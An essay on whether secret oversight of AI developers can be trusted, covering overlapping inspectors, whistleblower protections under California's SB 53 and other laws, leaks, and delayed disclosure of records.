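Someone who doubts what the NSA has said about the cryptographic weaknesses could turn to the congressional committees that oversee it, but their members also read the evidence in private. The public would then have to decide whether to trust the committees.

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the "recursive oversight problem". An outside overseer can stop the holder of some information from altering it or sharing more than it needs to. But the overseer then knows a great deal itself and could misuse it. Bluemke and colleagues worry mainly about misuse, but the same difficulty arises over whether the overseer's reports are honest:

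1. Only someone who sees secret evidence can check it.
2. Anyone who sees it and must keep silent about it is another secretive institution.
3. No secretive institution deserves trust unless somebody checks it.
4. So every checker needs another checker, and no check is ever enough.

All three premises are too strong. If they were true, the conclusion would follow, because there would be too few people with clearance to check every checker.

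Zero-knowledge proofs and similar methods allow some claims to be checked without revealing the information behind them. Bluemke and colleagues describe an auditor who searches hidden data for signs of fraud and learns only the result. The auditor can confirm that the search ran correctly, but someone still has to decide what to search for.

Some secret events also leave evidence with outsiders. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also kept another incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. A weak monitor that hasn't yet let anything through leaves no such evidence.

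Secrecy can be partial, contrary to the second premise. METR can publish a verdict while withholding the evidence behind it, and some employees of a secretive company may be free to speak. The third premise leaves open what sort of check is needed. Two inspectors can check each other, and an outsider can check an inspector without seeing real secrets, by planting 20 known faults in a practice exercise and counting how many the inspector reports. This tests skill better than candour, because the inspector faces no pressure from a company to hide a fake fault.

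### Several checkers

Suppose three inspectors each catch half of all serious faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%.

Now suppose that none of the three inspectors can see 40% of the faults. To catch half of all faults, each must catch five-sixths of the 60% they can see. Only one in 216 of those gets past all three, so together they catch about 60% of all faults. Adding a hundred more inspectors with the same blind spot couldn't raise the total above 60%.

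| | One inspector | Three with independent misses | Three with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 50% | 87.5% | About 60% |
| Chance of soundness after clean reports, starting from 80% | 89% | 97% | 91% |

The inspectors may not notice their shared blind spot. Two inspectors who work separately can estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the lengths of their lists and dividing by the number of faults that appear on both. If there are 100 faults and each inspector independently finds 50, their lists will typically have about 25 in common, and 50 × 50 / 25 gives the correct total of 100. With the blind spot, the lists would have about 42 in common, and the formula would give about 60. The inspectors would have found 58 faults between them, so they would conclude that they had nearly finished.

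Inspectors are less likely to miss the same problems when they look at different evidence, use different methods and don't read each other's drafts. The judges and committees that oversaw the NSA's telephone programme all relied on the same evidence, the NSA's description of it. Two evaluators who only send questions to a model will both miss a fault that shows up only in its training records. If several evaluators use the same AI system to read transcripts, they will all tend to miss whatever it misses.

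Inspectors also need to come from different backgrounds, which is hard in a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers on how to put California's SB 53 into practice. One of them works at Transluce. Since working on the report, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the act. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state agency needs people who understand the technology. But if experts at the company, the evaluator and the agency learned from each other what counts as a serious risk, they may all overlook the same risk.

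Counting inspectors can also make oversight look more thorough than it is. OpenAI's four embedded evaluators study different subjects, so many of the faults they might find still have only one outside inspector looking for them.

Having more inspectors may make each less diligent. The political scientist Tobias Gibson makes this point about intelligence agencies in Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014). Oversight takes effort, so each overseer would prefer that another did it. Suppose three inspectors relaxed until each caught only 20% of faults. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 49%, slightly fewer than a single diligent inspector. Giving each inspector some work that only it is responsible for would reduce this risk, as would publishing who checked what.

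### Insiders who may speak

Employees see things that no inspector asks about, so they are likely to miss different faults than inspectors do. Suppose an employee has a 30% chance of exposing any given serious fault, including those in the inspectors' blind spot. That employee and one inspector would together catch 65% of faults, more than the three inspectors who share a blind spot.

The chance that somebody speaks also depends on how many people know. If 50 employees know about a fault and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only five know, it is 10%. If better legal protection raised each person's chance to 5%, these figures would rise to 92% and 23%. In practice the employees' decisions aren't independent, because one public firing could frighten all 50.

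California, the European Union and the US Congress have approached the problem differently:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Adopted in 2019; the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act | Introduced in May 2025 |
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer at work | Employees; a version proposed for the annual defence bill adds contractors |
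| What they may report | Breaches of the law; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Breaches of the law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority; in some cases, the public | People inside the company and authorities outside it |

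SB 53's main addition is that some employees can report a danger that isn't illegal. They must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their firing, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

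LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report catastrophic risks, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial amount for one with revenue above $500 million, although an employee can also sue for damages.

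Under the act, the largest developers must give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. They don't show a report to an officer or director it accuses. This helps a board that wants to know what its managers are doing, but LawAI thinks a company could often work out who made an anonymous report, and the act doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying.

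An analysis by the California Assembly shows that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. Developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. The agency therefore becomes another secretive institution of the kind the second premise describes. Outside evaluators who might know whether a summary is accurate have no protection under SB 53 if they speak up.

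SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the public, even in an emergency. The EU directive protects them if the authorities have failed to act in time (normally three months) or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. But it mostly covers reports of breaches of the law, and it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

The federal bill would close a different gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. Current law might not protect that person, because protections for private-sector workers generally apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. It's uncertain whether binding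 rules will pass, since Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Soon afterwards OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Koch quotes Balesni as saying he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

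Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not help them much, because it protects employees who tell a manager, a colleague or a public authority, and METR is none of these. A company needs some rules about what staff may tell evaluators in order to let evaluators in safely. But an employee who thinks an evaluator has misunderstood something should be able to tell the evaluator without risking their job. Legislators could extend the law's protection to employees who tell approved evaluators, provided the evaluators had a duty to protect what they heard.

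### Can the public judge a leak?

When legal channels fail, someone may leak secrets to the press. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that even then, the public still relies on people it can't check. A leaker chooses which documents to release, and may do so to help a political party, hurt a rival or settle a grudge. The public doesn't see the motive or the documents left out.

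Sagar still thinks society needs leaks, because the usual checks on the government are weak. In an earlier article, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, he argued that voters can't punish what they don't know about. *Secrets and Leaks*, the CIA's review of his book, summarises his view that Congress can't regulate intelligence work in advance because it depends too much on the executive for information. Courts often defer to the government too, and Sagar approves of this, according to Posner in *Rahul Sagars Secret Leaks Reviewed by Eric Posner*. Sagar concludes that people should tolerate leaks, and sometimes celebrate them, but treat them sceptically, according to the publisher's summary on Hoopla.

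Sagar would keep leaking illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. But *Live and Let Leak* (Shafer, 2014) lists five conditions under which he thinks an official may break the law. The leak must reveal real wrongdoing, rest on evidence rather than hearsay, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also come forward by name, so that people can examine the motive. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013) adds an exception for gross wrongdoing, such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, where the leaker may stay anonymous.

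Sagar's demand that whistleblowers give their names is hard to reconcile with protecting them from retaliation, and it may achieve less than Sagar hopes. The three OpenAI researchers gave their names and published a letter, but people still disagree about why they lost their jobs, because the company holds most of the evidence that could settle the question. In many cases, it would be better for whistleblowers to give their names to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could then check for a grudge or a financial interest, such as a job offer from a competitor, without revealing the whistleblower's identity to the employer. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to keep such names confidential.

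A leaker's motive also matters less when other people can check the evidence. A genuine test result is still genuine if someone leaks it out of spite. After the Snowden disclosures, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could read the secret files itself, so nobody had to judge Snowden's character before deciding whether the telephone programme was lawful.

Selective leaking is the more serious problem. Ten alarming emails out of 10,000 may give a false picture even if all ten are genuine. But secretive institutions also choose what to release. American presidents have declassified documents that supported their account of events while keeping conflicting ones secret, as George W. Bush did over Iraq's weapons. Selective leaks and selective official accounts are both biased, but usually in opposite directions. A company misrepresented by a leak can release the emails that correct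 it. If it could do so safely and doesn't, readers have some reason to believe the leak. This argument is weaker when the missing context is dangerous to publish, as it could be with cyberattacks. In those cases, someone with the legal power to demand the whole file has to read it.

Sagar is right that a leak can't replace an inspection. It works better as a reason to start one.

### Opening the files later

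Officials in a secretive institution may also behave better if they know that people will read their files later. The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *Democracy Declassified* that a democracy can keep secrets during a crisis and still hold its leaders to account, if legislators and others can expose abuses afterwards. Leaders need public support and money for whatever they do next, so they have a reason not to commit abuses they expect to come out. That gives the public a reason to support a policy whose details it can't yet see.

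Colaresi compared how democracies fared in foreign-policy crises against non-democracies. Those with strong oversight of national security won more of their crises than those whose leaders had secrecy but weak oversight. This suggests that oversight needn't weaken a country, but it doesn't establish that oversight caused the victories, because countries with strong legislatures differ in many other ways.

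Good Authority also recounts his examples of leaders who faced consequences. President Nixon resigned over Watergate, and the Iran-contra affair reduced Ronald Reagan's public approval and his ability to pass laws. But both men were still in office when the facts came out. When exposure comes much later, it may improve the rules without punishing anyone. The National Security Archive credits the exposure of CIA assassination plots from the late 1950s and early 1960s with producing executive orders that banned political assassination. The ban could restrain later officials, but it came too late to restrain the people behind those plots.

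The deterrent can weaken quickly the longer the files stay closed. Suppose an executive gains $1 million by hiding a fault and would lose $10 million if it came out while she was still at the company, but nothing after she left. She has a 15% chance of leaving each year. If the files open in two years, there is a 72% chance that she is still there, so her expected loss is about $7.2 million. If they open in 25 years, the chance is under 2% and the expected loss is about $170,000. Hiding the fault becomes profitable if the files stay closed for more than about 14 years. If there is only a one in five chance that they ever open, that threshold falls to about four years.

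Governments often postpone disclosure for a long time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NRO Declassifies Secret Spy Satellite History*, people had sought the size of the American nuclear arsenal for more than half a century before the government released it in 2010. The same account describes how the Obama administration released four legal opinions on interrogation and torture in April 2009, three months after the administration that had closely guarded them left office.

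AI makes delayed disclosure harder to time. METR expected the danger from rogue deployments to change substantially within months, so a risk report that becomes public in five years may describe models that nobody still uses. If one of those models had already caused a disaster, the report would help investigators but come too late to protect the victims. Gibson makes a similar objection to Colaresi's approach, arguing that Congress should examine government actions when they happen. Some staff may also expect AI to change the world so much within a few years that they don't care what people will think of them afterwards.

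A better rule would make each file public once the reason for withholding it ends, such as when the developer has fixed a weakness or the internet has moved to newer cryptography. Each file would also need a release deadline that only an outside body could postpone, because a company could otherwise keep claiming that the danger remained. SB 53 never requires developers to publish the text they redact.

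A company could also keep executives answerable after they leave by holding back part of their shares until the files open and cancelling those shares if the files show deliberate concealment. In the example, that would keep the expected loss near $10 million however many times the executive changed jobs. None of this would help if the files were empty, and people may stop writing messages they expect strangers to read. Rules about which decisions staff must record, together with cryptographic commitments to the records, would make gaps easier to notice.

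### Where the regress stops

If several kinds of check cover the same institution, the public doesn't have to trust any one of them completely. This differs from the chain in the regress argument, where each checker answers only to the next. An inspector who wants to hide a fault has to hope that no second inspector repeats the work, that no employee who knows about the fault speaks up, and that the files stay closed until the fault no longer matters. The public still can't be sure that the inspector is honest, but it has other ways to learn about the fault.

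Suppose an employee with a 30% chance of exposing any fault helps the three inspectors who share a blind spot. Together they would catch about 72% of faults, and if they reported none, a reader's confidence that there are none would rise from 80% to 93%. Adding a fourth inspector with the same blind spot instead would leave it at 91%. Whether 93% is enough depends on what could go wrong. It might satisfy somebody choosing a chatbot, but a 7% chance of a serious undetected fault is alarming if that fault could kill thousands of people.

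These checks are weakest against a fault that inspectors can't see, that only a few employees know about, and that could do its damage before any files are opened. A secret training run at a developer could be such a fault. The regress argument is still largely right in such a case, because the public would be relying on the honesty of perhaps five people. A developer could make such cases rarer by telling more of its staff about every large training run, including some who don't work for the managers in charge of it.
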